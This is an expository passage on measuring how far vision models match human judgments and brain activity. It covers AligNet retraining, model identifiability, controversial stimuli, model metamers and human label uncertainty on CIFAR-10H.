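Höfling and colleagues propose an additional test that uses the relationships between brain regions. They compare a region in one person's brain with every visual region in another person's, which produces a list of similarity scores. For example, V1 might closely resemble V2, resemble V4 somewhat less, and have little in common with a region that responds to motion. They make a similar list for a model layer and correlate the two. A layer that resembles V1 should be about as similar to each of the other regions as V1 is.

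These lists were very consistent from person to person, but even top-ranked models often failed to reproduce them. Models that had tied on the ordinary scores differed sharply on this test. Höfling and colleagues suggest that ordinary scores may be enough for choosing a model to predict brain activity, but that claiming the model computes what the brain computes requires stronger evidence, such as a match on this test.

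## What happens to behavior when representations are made more human-like

A model can match people in both its representations and its behavior without one match causing the other. CLIP differs from an ordinary ImageNet classifier in its training images, its use of captions and its training objective, and any of these could make both its similarity structure and its errors more human-like. Correlations across existing models can't separate these explanations. Researchers can test the link more directly by making one model's representation more human-like, keeping the architecture and the test the same, and measuring whether its behavior changes.

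The experiments below train models directly on human or monkey data. Coarse labels and stylized images are also interventions, but they change the training task, and any human-likeness is a side effect.

Changing only one thing is difficult because retraining alters many weights at once. It also gives the model extra training, which might improve it even if the human data were useless. The best comparison is therefore with a control model retrained in the same way but without the human data.

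### How AligNet works

*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that vision models represent fine distinctions, such as those between dog breeds, fairly well but often miss broad relationships. One standard vision transformer represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits, apparently because of similar textures, colors or backgrounds.

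Human judgments could correct this, but the odd-one-out choices in THINGS cover only 1,854 objects. The researchers therefore used these choices to train a teacher model, which then produced as many artificial judgments as they needed. Their method, AligNet, has three steps.

1. Adjust the teacher. The teacher is a large version of SigLIP. The researchers kept its weights fixed and fitted a linear transformation of its vectors to the THINGS data. They fitted it to estimates of how people's choices would be divided among the three options, so that the teacher would also learn which trios are ambiguous. A penalty kept the transformation from disturbing the finer similarities. The teacher's agreement with people rose from 44% to 62%, with a human ceiling of 67%.
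2. Generate judgments. The adjusted teacher sorted the ImageNet photographs into 500 clusters. The researchers drew 10 million trios, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another, and the teacher gave a probability for each pair being the most similar.
3. Retrain other models, called students, to reproduce these probabilities.

If p is the teacher's probability for a pair and q is the student's, the students minimize

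average over trios of Σ p log(p/q) + λ‖θ − θ₀‖²

The sum covers the three pairs in a trio and is 0 when the student matches the teacher exactly. In the last term, θ stands for the student's weights and θ₀ for their values before retraining, so the term penalizes the loss of earlier learning.

A preprint of the same study (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) describes a control called UnAligNet. It skips the first step of the procedure, so the student models copy a SigLIP model that was not aligned with the human judgments.

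### Effects on similarity judgments

The table shows how often four of the students agreed with people's choices in THINGS. "Linear fit" means the researchers left the student's weights unchanged and fitted a transformation to its vectors, as they had for the teacher.

| Student and original training | Original | Linear fit | UnAligNet | AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, labeled photographs | 35% | 45% | 47% | 60% |
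| CapPa, writing captions | 41% | 61% | 47% | 62% |
| DINOv2, self-supervised | 51% | 61% | 49% | 62% |
| SigLIP, images and text | 43% | 62% | 46% | 63% |

AligNet brought all four models to about the same level, but probably in different ways. For the last three, the linear fit worked almost as well as retraining, so their vectors must already have contained the necessary information. ViT-B gained much less from the linear fit, and retraining seems to have reorganized its representation more deeply. About half of ViT-B's improvement also appeared with UnAligNet, so that half came from copying SigLIP rather than from the human judgments. DINOv2 gained nothing from UnAligNet.

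Muttenthaler and colleagues collected new odd-one-out choices from 473 people to test different kinds of similarity. Some trios had pictures from three unrelated categories, some had pictures from a single category, and some had two pictures from one category and one from another. The table gives the range across seven student models.

| Trios | Original models | After AligNet | Human ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
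| Three categories | 35–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| One category | 41–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two categories | 70–94% | 93–94% | 89% |

The models could exceed the ceiling by matching the majority's choices without individual people's lapses. The gains were largest for trios drawn from three different categories, which most resemble the THINGS data. The gains were smaller for trios from a single category, and the human data explain less of them. ViT-B rose from 46% to 60% on these single-category trios, but UnAligNet alone raised it to 57%. DINOv1, an older self-supervised model, already scored 63% and did not improve.

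Results on other similarity tasks were similar. ViT-B's correlation with how people arranged one set of pictures by similarity rose from 0.06 to 0.75. AligNet models also matched people's similarity ratings for pairs of animals and pairs of cars better than the original models did. There was no clear difference for fruit, furniture and vegetables, perhaps because THINGS has fewer of them.

AligNet also made the models' uncertainty match people's hesitation more closely. For trios from three categories, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's response times was between −0.01 and 0.18 before AligNet and about 0.5 after. The researchers did not train the models on response times, but they trained the teacher on estimates of human uncertainty, so this behavior is fairly similar to what they trained.

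The instructions in one further test may have exaggerated AligNet's advantage in matching human similarity judgments. The researchers picked the 200 pairs of photographs on which an AligNet model and its control, UnAligNet, disagreed most, with each pair drawn from a single category. Similarity ratings from 49 people had a correlation of 0.64 with the AligNet model and −0.12 with UnAligNet. But people were told to ignore superficial visual features rather than use their own idea of similarity, and UnAligNet seemed to separate pictures by such features, including color and style.

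### Effects on classification

AligNet trains models' similarity judgments, so it matters more whether their other behavior changes. Muttenthaler and colleagues froze each model and trained a new linear readout on its vectors, using only one labeled picture per category. Across ten data sets and four models, AligNet raised this one-shot accuracy in 32 of 40 cases. DINOv2's accuracy on cat and dog breeds rose to 2.7 times its original level.

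The UnAligNet control considerably weakens the case that human-like representations make learning easier. UnAligNet models also improved at one-shot learning, and their performance was much closer to that of AligNet models than the original models' was. Muttenthaler and colleagues attribute the improvement in large part to the teacher and the retraining method. The human judgments added a small benefit, since AligNet beat UnAligNet in 80 of 110 combinations of model and data set.

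Two other comparisons in the preprint support the same conclusion. One-shot learning was substantially worse when the trios were drawn at random than when they were drawn from clusters, so the choice of pictures mattered as well as the judgments about them. When the researchers retrained two models directly on the human choices in THINGS, one-shot accuracy on ImageNet was almost always lower than the original model's. The same human data can therefore help or harm classification, depending on how they are used.

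The researchers also tested the models on unfamiliar input. In BREEDS, a set of four tests, a readout might learn the category "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers and then have to recognize poodles and German shepherds as dogs. AligNet improved every model on all four. It also raised accuracy by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that models tend to get wrong.

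BREEDS tests the broad category structure that AligNet teaches. A transformer trained from random weights on only AligNet's artificial judgments did as well on two of the BREEDS tests as models with ordinary pretraining, and only slightly worse on the other two. But its one-shot accuracy on ImageNet was about 27%, compared with 56% for a SigLIP model of the same size. Learning broad categories, such as dogs, is evidently not enough to distinguish ImageNet's thousand narrower ones.

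The benefits were smaller on tests further from the training task. Accuracy rose by an average of 1.8 points on blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted photographs and by 1.4 points on drawings, sculptures and other renditions, but the SigLIP models became slightly worse on both. AligNet had a negligible or harmful effect on how the newer SigLIP 2 handled such unfamiliar inputs. Muttenthaler and colleagues say this fits the method's purpose, which isn't to correct mistakes caused by corruption or artistic style.

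They also tested judgments about small image patches, where people had decided which of two distorted patches looked more like the original. The models' agreement with people hardly changed, usually by less than one percentage point. However, this test used the models' early layers, and AligNet mainly affects the last ones.

Muttenthaler and colleagues do not report error consistency, so it is unknown whether AligNet models fail on the same images as people. This can't be inferred from accuracy, because a more accurate model may have lost errors it shared with people or errors that only it made. AligNet also changed accuracy only a little on the corrupted photographs and renditions, which resemble the images on which researchers usually measure κ. Since the retrained models are public, someone could test directly whether more human-like similarity judgments bring more human-like errors. They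 could give AligNet and UnAligNet models the same readout and compare each model's κ with people on the model-vs-human images.

### Can very low alignment help too?

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, predicted a U-shaped relationship between alignment and learning from a few examples. Models whose representations agree very well or very poorly with people's should learn better than those in between.

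The prediction comes from information theory, and a simple case conveys the idea. Suppose a model has to learn categories that people defined, and each of its comparisons ("is A closer to B or to C?") disagrees with the human answer with probability *e*. The information about the human answer that the model lacks is then

H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

The missing information is 0 bits if the model always agrees or never agrees, because a source that is always wrong is as informative as one that is always right. It is 1 bit at *e* = 0.5 and 0.72 bits at both *e* = 0.2 and *e* = 0.8.

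Sucholutsky and Griffiths found the U-shape in an analysis of 491 vision models. Highly aligned models were also more robust to natural adversarial images and to changes in the type of image. They concluded that alignment with people is often sufficient, but not necessary, for good few-shot learning.

The 491 models were ready-made, so this evidence is correlational, and models with low alignment may learn well for reasons unrelated to the theory. AligNet fits the right-hand side of the U, where more alignment should help. It can't easily confirm the left-hand side, because comparing models before and after retraining would not reveal a dip in between. Under the theory, a model that learns less well after being made slightly more human-like could still benefit from full alignment.

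### Training toward brains and toward image regions

In *Aligning model and macaque inferior temporal cortex representations*, Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2022) trained networks to match recordings from monkeys' inferotemporal cortex while preserving the networks' ability to recognize objects. The resulting networks resembled the brain to different degrees, and the researchers checked this similarity on monkeys they had not used for training.

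The networks that matched the monkeys' brain recordings better also agreed better with human behavior in object recognition, and adversarial images fooled them less. This is stronger evidence of a link than the CORnet-S results, because the researchers deliberately varied similarity to the brain and behavior changed with it. The improvements extended to images with different statistics but not to object categories missing from the recordings, which suggests that the networks had not acquired a generally more human way of recognizing objects.

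Adversarial training starts with robustness instead. Qian and colleagues tested whether training networks to ignore tiny changes to an image, as people do, would make the whole representation more brain-like. The training made the networks much less similar to ordinary ones, but it did not improve their scores for the match to monkeys. So although Dapello and colleagues found that more brain-like networks were more robust, the reverse does not hold.

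Yet adversarial training made ResNet-50's errors somewhat more human-like on the model-vs-human benchmark, so it may change errors without improving the match to a brain. This is only a tentative example of a dissociation, because the two results come from different networks, images and species.

*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2022) compared the regions of a photograph that people and 84 networks rely on to recognize the object. The more accurate networks tended to rely on regions less like those people use. The researchers then trained a classifier with an added penalty for any mismatch between its map of important regions and the human map. This method, the neural harmonizer, made the network's regions more human-like and improved its accuracy, so the trade-off among existing networks was not inevitable.

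The effect extended to brain data. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023) reports that recent gains in ImageNet accuracy have come with worse predictions of inferotemporal activity, and that harmonized networks avoid this trade-off. But a map shows where a system finds its evidence, not what that evidence is. A person and a network may both rely on a cat's ear, with the person using its outline and the network its fur. The harmonizer doesn't directly correct such a difference.

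Training on human judgments can also improve the match to monkeys' brains. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, described the similarity structure of each of 162 models by 50 dimensions, such as one that groups pictures of animals. They then measured each dimension's universality, which is how consistently it recurred in the other models. The more universal a model's dimensions were, the better it predicted inferotemporal activity (a correlation of 0.74) and people's odd-one-out choices (0.76).

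To go beyond correlation, the researchers compared nine models before and after retraining with AligNet. Universality rose in eight of the nine, and predictions of both monkey brain activity and human choices improved. Better predictions of human choices were expected, since AligNet trains for something similar. The improvement on brain activity is more interesting because the training used no monkey recordings. However, this comparison can't separate the effect of human judgments from the effect of copying SigLIP, and the nine models aren't independent tests because they all learned from the same teacher model.

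### When the best-fitting model is the wrong one

AligNet's teacher, SigLIP, shows a problem with any method that fits a model to human data. After the linear fit, SigLIP agreed with people about as often as the best vision models do. This agreement may not mean that its representation resembled ours to begin with, because the fit could have created much of the resemblance.

In the four-item example, suppose people's judgments follow the original arrangement, in which A is (10, 1), B is (10, −1) and C is (−10, 1), so they pick C as the odd one out. Model 1 has this arrangement. Model 2 has the rescaled one, with A at (1, 10), B at (1, −10) and C at (−1, 10), and picks B. Without any fitting, Model 1 clearly predicts the judgments better. But a linear fit can multiply Model 2's first number by 10 and its second by 0.1, after which the two models make identical predictions. Model 2 then predicts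 people's judgments much better than before, and its predictions no longer show that its original representation was wrong.

Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, measured how often comparing models after fitting them to human judgments leads to the wrong conclusion. They fitted a linear transformation for each of 20 vision models to 4.5 million of the THINGS judgments. They then used one of the fitted models to generate artificial choices, with as much random variation as real people show. They fitted all 20 models, including the one that had generated the choices, to these choices from scratch and tested them on new images. If the procedure worked, the model that had generated the choices should have predicted them best.

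When the models were fitted to a few thousand choices, the correct one scored highest in less than 20% of simulations, compared with 5% expected by chance. The rate was below 50% with 100,000 choices and below 80% even with 4.2 million. Overfitting in the usual sense can't explain this, because every score came from images left out of the fit.

Testing for a broader match did not help much. In a larger set of 30 models, Avitan and Golan checked whether the winning model at least had the same type of training as the true model (labels, self-supervision, or images with text). It did in 74% of the simulations, and it had the same type of architecture (convolutional network or transformer) in only 70%.

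The mistakes were also systematic. One version of CLIP often came out as the best match when another model had generated the data. Models with more units have more adjustable weights, but reducing every model to 500 principal components did not reduce the mistakes. The amount the fit had to change a model's geometry mattered more, and models that changed a lot were the hardest to identify.

The four-item example explains this too. Suppose the fitted Model 2 generates the data. Its choices now follow Model 1's arrangement, which Model 1 can reproduce unchanged, while Model 2 has to relearn the rescaling from limited data. Avitan and Golan's procedure also penalizes large transformations, which adds to Model 1's advantage. Model 1 will therefore tend to win even though Model 2 generated every choice. In the simulations, models were also harder to identify when their fitted representations varied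 along many directions.

The researchers compared no fitting, a separate weight for each unit, a transformation to only ten dimensions, and an unrestricted transformation. Each increase in flexibility improved the prediction of real human choices but made it harder to tell which model was right. With the unrestricted fit, several models came close to the human ceiling, and none was significantly better than all the others.

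The exact rates depend on which models are compared, and they apply to odd-one-out choices, not to brain recordings. The simulations were also too easy in one way, because the right model was always among the candidates. In a real experiment, the right model is the mental process people actually use, and none of the 20 candidates is likely to match it exactly.

AligNet is still a useful way to improve models, but their scores after retraining are almost no help in determining which of them resembled people to begin with. Retraining is even more flexible than a linear fit, and it brought student models with very different training histories to nearly the same level of agreement with people. To tell such models apart, Avitan and Golan recommend testing them on images unlike those used for fitting, or on images chosen because the models disagree about them.

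## Predicting how a model will classify unfamiliar inputs

A human-likeness score measures how closely a model matches people on the images tested. Users often also need to know whether the model will answer as people would on inputs unlike any they have checked. To find out which scores predict this, researchers can score many models at each level of agreement on one set of items, then measure how often each model gives people's answers on a different kind of item. The best score is the one that most closely predicts how often models give people's answers on the new items.

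Such a test needs many models. With 17, a correlation has to exceed about 0.48 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, while with 86, 0.21 is enough. The test also has to rule out accuracy as the explanation, since a model that recognizes more objects will usually agree with people more often, whatever its strategy. If κ correlates at 0.6 with agreement on the new items, and accuracy correlates at 0.7 with both, the correlation that remains after accounting for accuracy is (0.6 − 0.7 × 0.7) / (1 − 0.7²), or about 0.22.

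No study discussed here meets all these conditions, but several come close. Their results depend on what makes the input unfamiliar.

| Kind of novelty | Example | What has predicted agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| New examples of known kinds | An unseen photograph of a wolf | For similarity judgments, a fit to judgments of other photographs |
| Distorted images | The same photograph, blurred | Responses to other distorted images, if they are about equally hard |
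| New categories | "Metallic" objects, learned from feedback | Odd-one-out choices, moderately well |
| Images built to expose differences | An image that one network labels 3 and another labels 7 | No human-likeness score so far |

New photographs of familiar things are the easiest case. Transformations fitted to people's odd-one-out choices also work on images not used in the fitting, although Avitan and Golan showed that the model that predicts best may be the wrong one. For distorted images, Ahlert and colleagues found that models with higher behavioral scores on one distortion tended to have higher scores on others, while scores for matching brain activity did little to predict them. But Xu and colleagues found that many models with human-like errors under mild distortion ranked much lower under severe distortion.

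### Learning a new category

*Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2023) came closest to the full test for new categories. In the study, 91 people learned a category from scratch. On each of 120 trials, a person saw a photograph from THINGS, decided which of two dinosaurs would want the object as a gift, and was then told the right answer. No photograph appeared twice, so memorizing answers didn't help.

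The hidden rule came from one of the dimensions that describe people's odd-one-out choices. Depending on the participant, one dinosaur wanted the more metallic, more food-related or more animal-related half of the objects. In a second task, 82 people chose between two photographs on each of 60 trials. The reward for each photograph, from 0 to 100, depended on one of the same three dimensions.

The researchers then tested 86 pretrained models, including some language models that received only the objects' names. They gave each model a simple new readout and retrained it before every trial on the photographs the participant had already seen. They measured how well the readout's output predicted the participant's next choice, whether or not that choice was right. Their score was

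McFadden's R² = 1 − L(model) / L(random)

where L is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the person's choices, added up over trials. Random guessing scores 0. A model that gave every choice the person made a probability of 0.7 would score 0.49.

All but one of the models predicted people's choices better than chance. Versions of CLIP were the seven best predictors in the category task and the six best in the reward task. In the category task, 16 models, 14 of them versions of CLIP, predicted choices better than the human-derived dimensions the rules were based on. To beat those dimensions, a model presumably has to capture some of people's mistakes as well as the rule.

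Demircan and colleagues also compared these results with the models' scores on existing measures of alignment.

| Existing measure | Correlation with predicting people's learning |
|---|---|
| Odd-one-out choices, after a linear fit | 0.61 |
| Odd-one-out choices, from unchanged vectors | 0.54 |
| A separate set of similarity judgments | 0.35 |
| Fine-grained choices between two images | None found |
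| Image regions that people rely on | −0.48 |

A correlation of about 0.6 would put roughly 70% of model pairs in the right order. The correlation is the best evidence that agreement at one level predicts behavior on something new. But the learning tasks used the same image collection as the odd-one-out task, and their rules came from the odd-one-out judgments, so the 0.35 for separate similarity judgments is a better guide to how far the result generalizes.

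The models' general ability may also explain part of the correlation. A model can't predict how someone learns to sort metallic objects unless its representation separates them from other objects. The number of images a model was trained on (a correlation of 0.52) and its size (0.48) predicted people's choices almost as well as the odd-one-out scores did.

If human-like similarity judgments cause human-like learning, training models to match those judgments should make them learn more like people. Demircan and colleagues tested three sets of models that other researchers had made more human-like. One set was trained with the neural harmonizer. Another, DreamSim, was trained on people's similarity judgments of synthetic images. The third, gLocal, was adjusted to fit the THINGS odd-one-out choices without disturbing the finer similarities. None of the three methods consistently improved predictions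 of people's choices, and DreamSim made them worse. The gLocal result is the most surprising because these models were trained on the same judgments the rules were based on, yet they improved only in some cases.

Representational similarity gave equally mixed results. Across the vision and language models, the CKA score between a model's activations and the human-derived dimensions correlated at 0.67 with how well the model predicted people's choices, higher than any of the measures in the table. But the researchers also compared models with the same architecture and training images, some trained with CLIP's image-text objective and some on the images alone. The image-text models predicted people's choices better, even though the image-only models had higher CKA scores. A measure that correlates strongly with prediction across ready-made models can therefore still rank two particular models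 in the wrong order.

### Images on which two models disagree

Many models classify ordinary test images almost perfectly, so those images can't show which model classifies more like a person. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, therefore generated images on which two models disagree. At least one model must then differ from people, whatever people answer.

To make an image that model A classifies as a 3 and model B as a 7, the researchers started with random noise and repeatedly adjusted the pixels to raise this score:

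controversiality = the smallest of p_A(3), 1 − p_A(7), p_B(7) and 1 − p_B(3)

p_A(3) is the probability model A assigns to the image containing a 3. If A gives 0.95 for a 3 and 0.10 for a 7, while B gives 0.90 for a 7 and 0.20 for a 3, the four values are 0.95, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.80, and the score is the lowest, 0.80. The researchers kept images that scored at least 0.75.

They did this for every pairing of nine models trained on MNIST, the collection of handwritten digits. Thirty people then saw 720 of these images and 100 ordinary ones, and rated how likely each of the ten digits was to be present. They could give a high rating to several digits or to none. A model's score was the average correlation between its probabilities and each person's ratings.

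Most of the models were discriminative, meaning they had learned only to tell the digits apart. When the researchers designed images to make two of these models disagree, the images usually looked meaningless to people, yet one model confidently detected a 3 and the other a 7. Other models were generative, meaning they had learned what images of each digit look like. When the researchers designed images to make a generative model and a discriminative model disagree, people nearly always saw a digit, and it was the one the generative model had detected.

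Models that were nearly equal on ordinary images differed on unfamiliar ones because many strategies, including shortcuts, work on images like those in the training set. Golan and colleagues give the example of a network that has to separate pets from wild animals. Owners usually photograph pets with phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras, so the network could succeed by detecting traces of the camera. Its errors become visible only on images where the type of camera no longer predicts the type of animal.

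A generative model called Analysis by Synthesis best predicted people's judgments over the whole set of digit images, but it did worse than the discriminative models on the ordinary digits alone. Agreement with people on ordinary digits would therefore have been a poor basis for choosing a model to predict their judgments of the unfamiliar images.

A second experiment tested seven models on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. A hybrid of the generative and discriminative approaches performed best overall, though a discriminative network performed best on the ordinary photographs. On the controversial images, the hybrid did not significantly outperform networks with adversarial training. No model reached the human ceiling in either experiment.

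These two experiments show that rankings can change, but they include too few models to measure how well one ranking predicts another. Many of the images also contained nothing recognizable, so people could only reject every category. Those images test whether a model can detect that no object is present, rather than where it puts the boundary between two categories.

### A harder test for robust networks

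In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to avoid meaningless images. They searched the generator's inputs instead of adjusting pixels, so the results still looked like objects of some kind. Their search method tries a batch of candidates, then samples the next batch based on which did best.

The study compared four large ImageNet classifiers, two convolutional networks and two transformers, all with adversarial training. The 1,008 images involved eight categories, including lion, golden retriever and race car. For each image, ten of the 60 participants chose between the two labels on which the models disagreed.

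Each model agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the images built to target that model. The majority answer of the other participants predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even when all ten people gave the same answer, the models' agreement with them stayed close to 50%.

The two models in a pair always give opposite answers, so every human response matches exactly one of them, and the four models' scores have to average about 50%. The meaningful result is that no model stood out. In simulations where one model classified as people do, that model scored 85.5% to 87.9%, which would leave the other three averaging about 38%.

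Images that target other models give a fairer estimate of a model's overall agreement with people. On these, the four models scored 64.6% to 72.0%. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 more adversarially trained networks that had not been used to make the images. These networks agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. So each model has some failures of its own in addition to those it shares with other robust networks. Because the images were selected for causing disagreement, none of these figures estimates how often the models would differ from people in ordinary use.

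Among the 17 networks, neither size, accuracy on ordinary photographs, nor accuracy under adversarial attack predicted agreement with people (correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.15). With so few networks, and accuracies on ordinary photographs all between 70% and 80%, the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. There is also good reason to expect a weak relationship, because adversarial training keeps a network's answers stable under tiny changes to natural images but does not directly constrain its answers to images that differ more.

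### Different images with the same activations

Vision scientists call physically different lights that look the same color to people "metamers". Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made the equivalent for neural networks. They recorded a network's activations at one layer for a natural image, then adjusted a noise image until it produced nearly the same activations. Since each layer depends only on the one before it, all later layers also match, including the final answer.

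If a network discards only the information that people also ignore when recognizing an object, people should recognize its metamers. People mostly recognized metamers generated from the activations of early layers. Recognition fell for later layers, and for the last layers of ten standard vision networks it was near chance in a task with 16 categories. Many of these images looked like noise. For networks trained to recognize spoken words, sound metamers from later layers were also harder for people to recognize.

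Metamers remained hard to recognize after self-supervised training or training on stylized images, even though the latter affects shape bias. Adversarial training made them considerably easier to recognize, though still harder than natural images.

A similarity score computed only on natural images can miss such a difference completely. Suppose a person represents two features of an image, a network represents only the first, and the two features always have the same value in natural images. Three natural images might then have the feature values (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). The network's distances between them are 1, 1 and 2, and the person's are 1.4, 1.4 and 2.8, so the two similarity matrices have a correlation of 1. An artificial image at (1, 3) is identical to the first image for the network, but closest to the second for the person. No similarity measure could have revealed this from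 the three natural images, because the two features have the same value in each of them.

Like people, other networks usually failed to recognize a network's late-layer metamers, and the ones they did recognize were mostly those that people recognized. Feather and colleagues conclude that each network ignores some differences between inputs for reasons peculiar to itself. People might have such peculiarities too, but nobody can read out a person's activations and make a metamer from them. The researchers doubt that these peculiarities are inevitable, since changes to training and architecture reduced them in networks. They also point out that passing the metamer test proves little, because a system that merely copied its input would pass.

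In *MAME*, Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026) developed a more direct way to search for human metamers. Their program alters a photograph along directions taken from a network's activations and adjusts the size of the change according to whether the participant can still tell the result from the original. People were less sensitive to changes based on the network's early layers than to those based on its later layers. This doesn't contradict the finding that late-layer metamers are the hardest to recognize, because looking the same is a stricter criterion than showing the same kind of object.

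The metamer study also included something close to the predictive test. For 26 vision models, the researchers compared how recognizable the metamers were with the models' Brain-Score results for four visual areas. The correlations were modest for V4 and inferotemporal cortex, and none was significant after correction for multiple tests. Measurement noise can't explain this, since it would have allowed a correlation of up to 0.92 for inferotemporal cortex. Accuracy on the distorted images of the model-vs-human benchmark was no better a predictor of recognizability, with a correlation of −0.17.

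The relationship was weak partly because the models' brain scores were all fairly similar. Bosch and colleagues note more generally that networks with very different designs now match neural data about equally well. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, by Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), reports that on some standard recordings from monkeys and people, models reach about 90% of the level at which one brain predicts another. The paper proposes that a model should pass only if its differences from individual brains are statistically indistinguishable from the differences between brains, and if its behavior meets the same standard. This is stricter than most current practice, but with recordings from only a few animals, a model could pass because the test was too weak to detect a difference. A pass would also apply only to the kind of images used.

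### Testing current models

Most of the networks in these experiments are image classifiers, and many are small or old. Making a metamer requires a model's activations, so outsiders can't make one for a closed model. The search that Reznik and colleagues used requires only the probabilities a model assigns to the categories, so it could work for closed models whose developers share them.

The closest evidence on frontier models comes from Athreya and Malladi's four Gestalt tasks, where a model's rank on one task only weakly predicted its rank on another. Knowing a model's vendor didn't help much either. On the task of picking the odd color, agreement with people varied by at least 32 percentage points among the models of each closed-model vendor. However, the study compared different tasks and did not vary how unfamiliar the images were.

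Researchers could run much of the full test with the images and all 10,080 human judgments that Reznik and colleagues have released. They could compute brain scores, odd-one-out agreement and κ on standard images for a large and varied group of open models, then see which of these measures predicts a model's agreement with people on the 1,008 new images after accounting for accuracy. They would have to leave out the four networks used to make the images, and their close relatives, because the images were designed to make those four fail.

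## Borderline cases on which people disagree

If 100 people see a blurry photograph of an animal, 60 might answer "wolf" and 40 "husky". A test with "wolf" as the only correct label would count the 40 as wrong, although the photograph may not contain enough detail to tell which it is. It would also count a model as correct whether the model assigns "wolf" a probability of 0.65 or 0.99, even though only 60% of people chose "wolf".

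Comparing a model's answer with each person's favors a model that always gives the majority answer. If 60% of people label an image "wolf" and the rest all choose one other label, a model that always answers "wolf" agrees with 60% of them, whereas two people picked at random agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). To find out whether a model treats such images as people do, researchers have to compare its probabilities with the full distribution of human answers.

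### Scoring a spread of answers

Two measures are common. If p is the share of people who gave an answer and q is the model's probability for it, then

cross-entropy = −Σ p ln q

Hellinger distance = √(½ Σ (√p − √q)²)

where the sums cover all possible answers. Lower values mean a closer match. The table scores three models on the photograph above.

| Probability of wolf and husky | Top answer | Cross-entropy | Hellinger distance |
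|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 and 0.35 | wolf | 0.68 | 0.04 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | wolf | 1.85 | 0.41 |
| 0.45 and 0.55 | husky | 0.72 | 0.11 |

The model in the middle row matches the majority answer but not the spread of people's answers. The model in the bottom row comes much closer to that spread, even though it misses the majority answer. A perfect match would have a Hellinger distance of 0, but its cross-entropy would still be 0.67 because people disagree. This minimum depends on the images, so cross-entropies are comparable only between models tested on the same images.

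Measuring how people's answers divide requires a large sample. If 60% of people would answer "wolf", the share in a sample will typically be off by about 20 percentage points with six people, 7 with 50, and 4 with 134.

The spread of answers also doesn't show how consistent each person is. A 60–40 split could mean that 60% of people always answer "wolf", or that each person gives that answer 60% of the time. A model that matches the spread can predict how a crowd will answer, but may not predict how a particular person will.

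### How similarity becomes a category

The exemplar model, a long-standing theory in psychology, describes how people might get from similarity to a category. It assumes that a person compares a new item with remembered examples of each category. In the version that Robert Nosofsky published in 1986, the chance of choosing category A is

P(A) = Σ exp(−c × distance to each example of A) / Σ exp(−c × distance to each example of any category)

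The constant c sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Suppose a person remembers one wolf, at a distance of 1 from the new animal, and one husky, at a distance of 1.2. With c = 1, the chance of "wolf" is 0.368 / (0.368 + 0.301), or 55%. With c = 10, it is 88%. So one system can be almost undecided while another with the same distances is fairly confident. Raising c from 1 to 10 has the same effect as multiplying every distance by 10. RSA and CKA ignore such uniform scaling, so even a perfect score on them gives no information about c.

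People may also pay more attention to some differences than to others. The exemplar model represents this with attention weights, which add up to 1:

distance = √(w₁ × (difference on dimension 1)² + w₂ × (difference on dimension 2)²)

Suppose an item differs from the only example of A just on the first dimension, by 1, and from the only example of B just on the second, by 1.2.

| Attention weights | Distance to A | Distance to B | Chance of A if c = 10 |
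|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 80% |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 46% |

Equal weights favor A, while weights of 0.6 and 0.4 favor B. The same shift in attention makes no practical difference to a clear case. For example, an item that differs from A by (0.2, 0) and from B by (0, 2) goes to A with either set of weights. Two systems could therefore agree on thousands of ordinary images and disagree mainly on the borderline ones.

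People's answers also depend on which examples they remember. If the person with c = 1 remembers a second husky, at a distance of 1.5, their chance of answering "wolf" falls from 55% to 41%.

Two systems can therefore share the same geometry and still place a category boundary differently. In the four-item example, the two readouts disagreed because each used a different number. Here both systems use both numbers, but weighting them slightly differently can change the answer.

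### Human answers for 10,000 photographs

For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected 511,400 answers about the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, about 51 per image. The photographs are only 32 by 32 pixels, so some are hard to recognize. People chose one of ten categories, such as cat, dog, deer or truck, for each image. The data set, CIFAR-10H, records the distribution of answers for each image.

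People agreed about most of the images, and about 30% of the images accounted for most of the uncertainty. According to *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021), as classifiers become more accurate, a larger share of their remaining errors falls on images that people are unsure about.

Peterson and colleagues compared the spread of people's answers with the probabilities from eight types of convolutional network. The networks had first learned from 50,000 other photographs with one label each. The researchers then trained them further on most of the CIFAR-10H images, using several kinds of label, and tested them on the rest. The table gives the cross-entropy between people's answers and the probabilities from three of the networks.

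| Training | VGG | DenseNet | PyramidNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training only | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Further training with one label per image | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Further training with blended images and labels | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Further training with the average human spread for each category | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Further training with the human spread for each image | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.28 |

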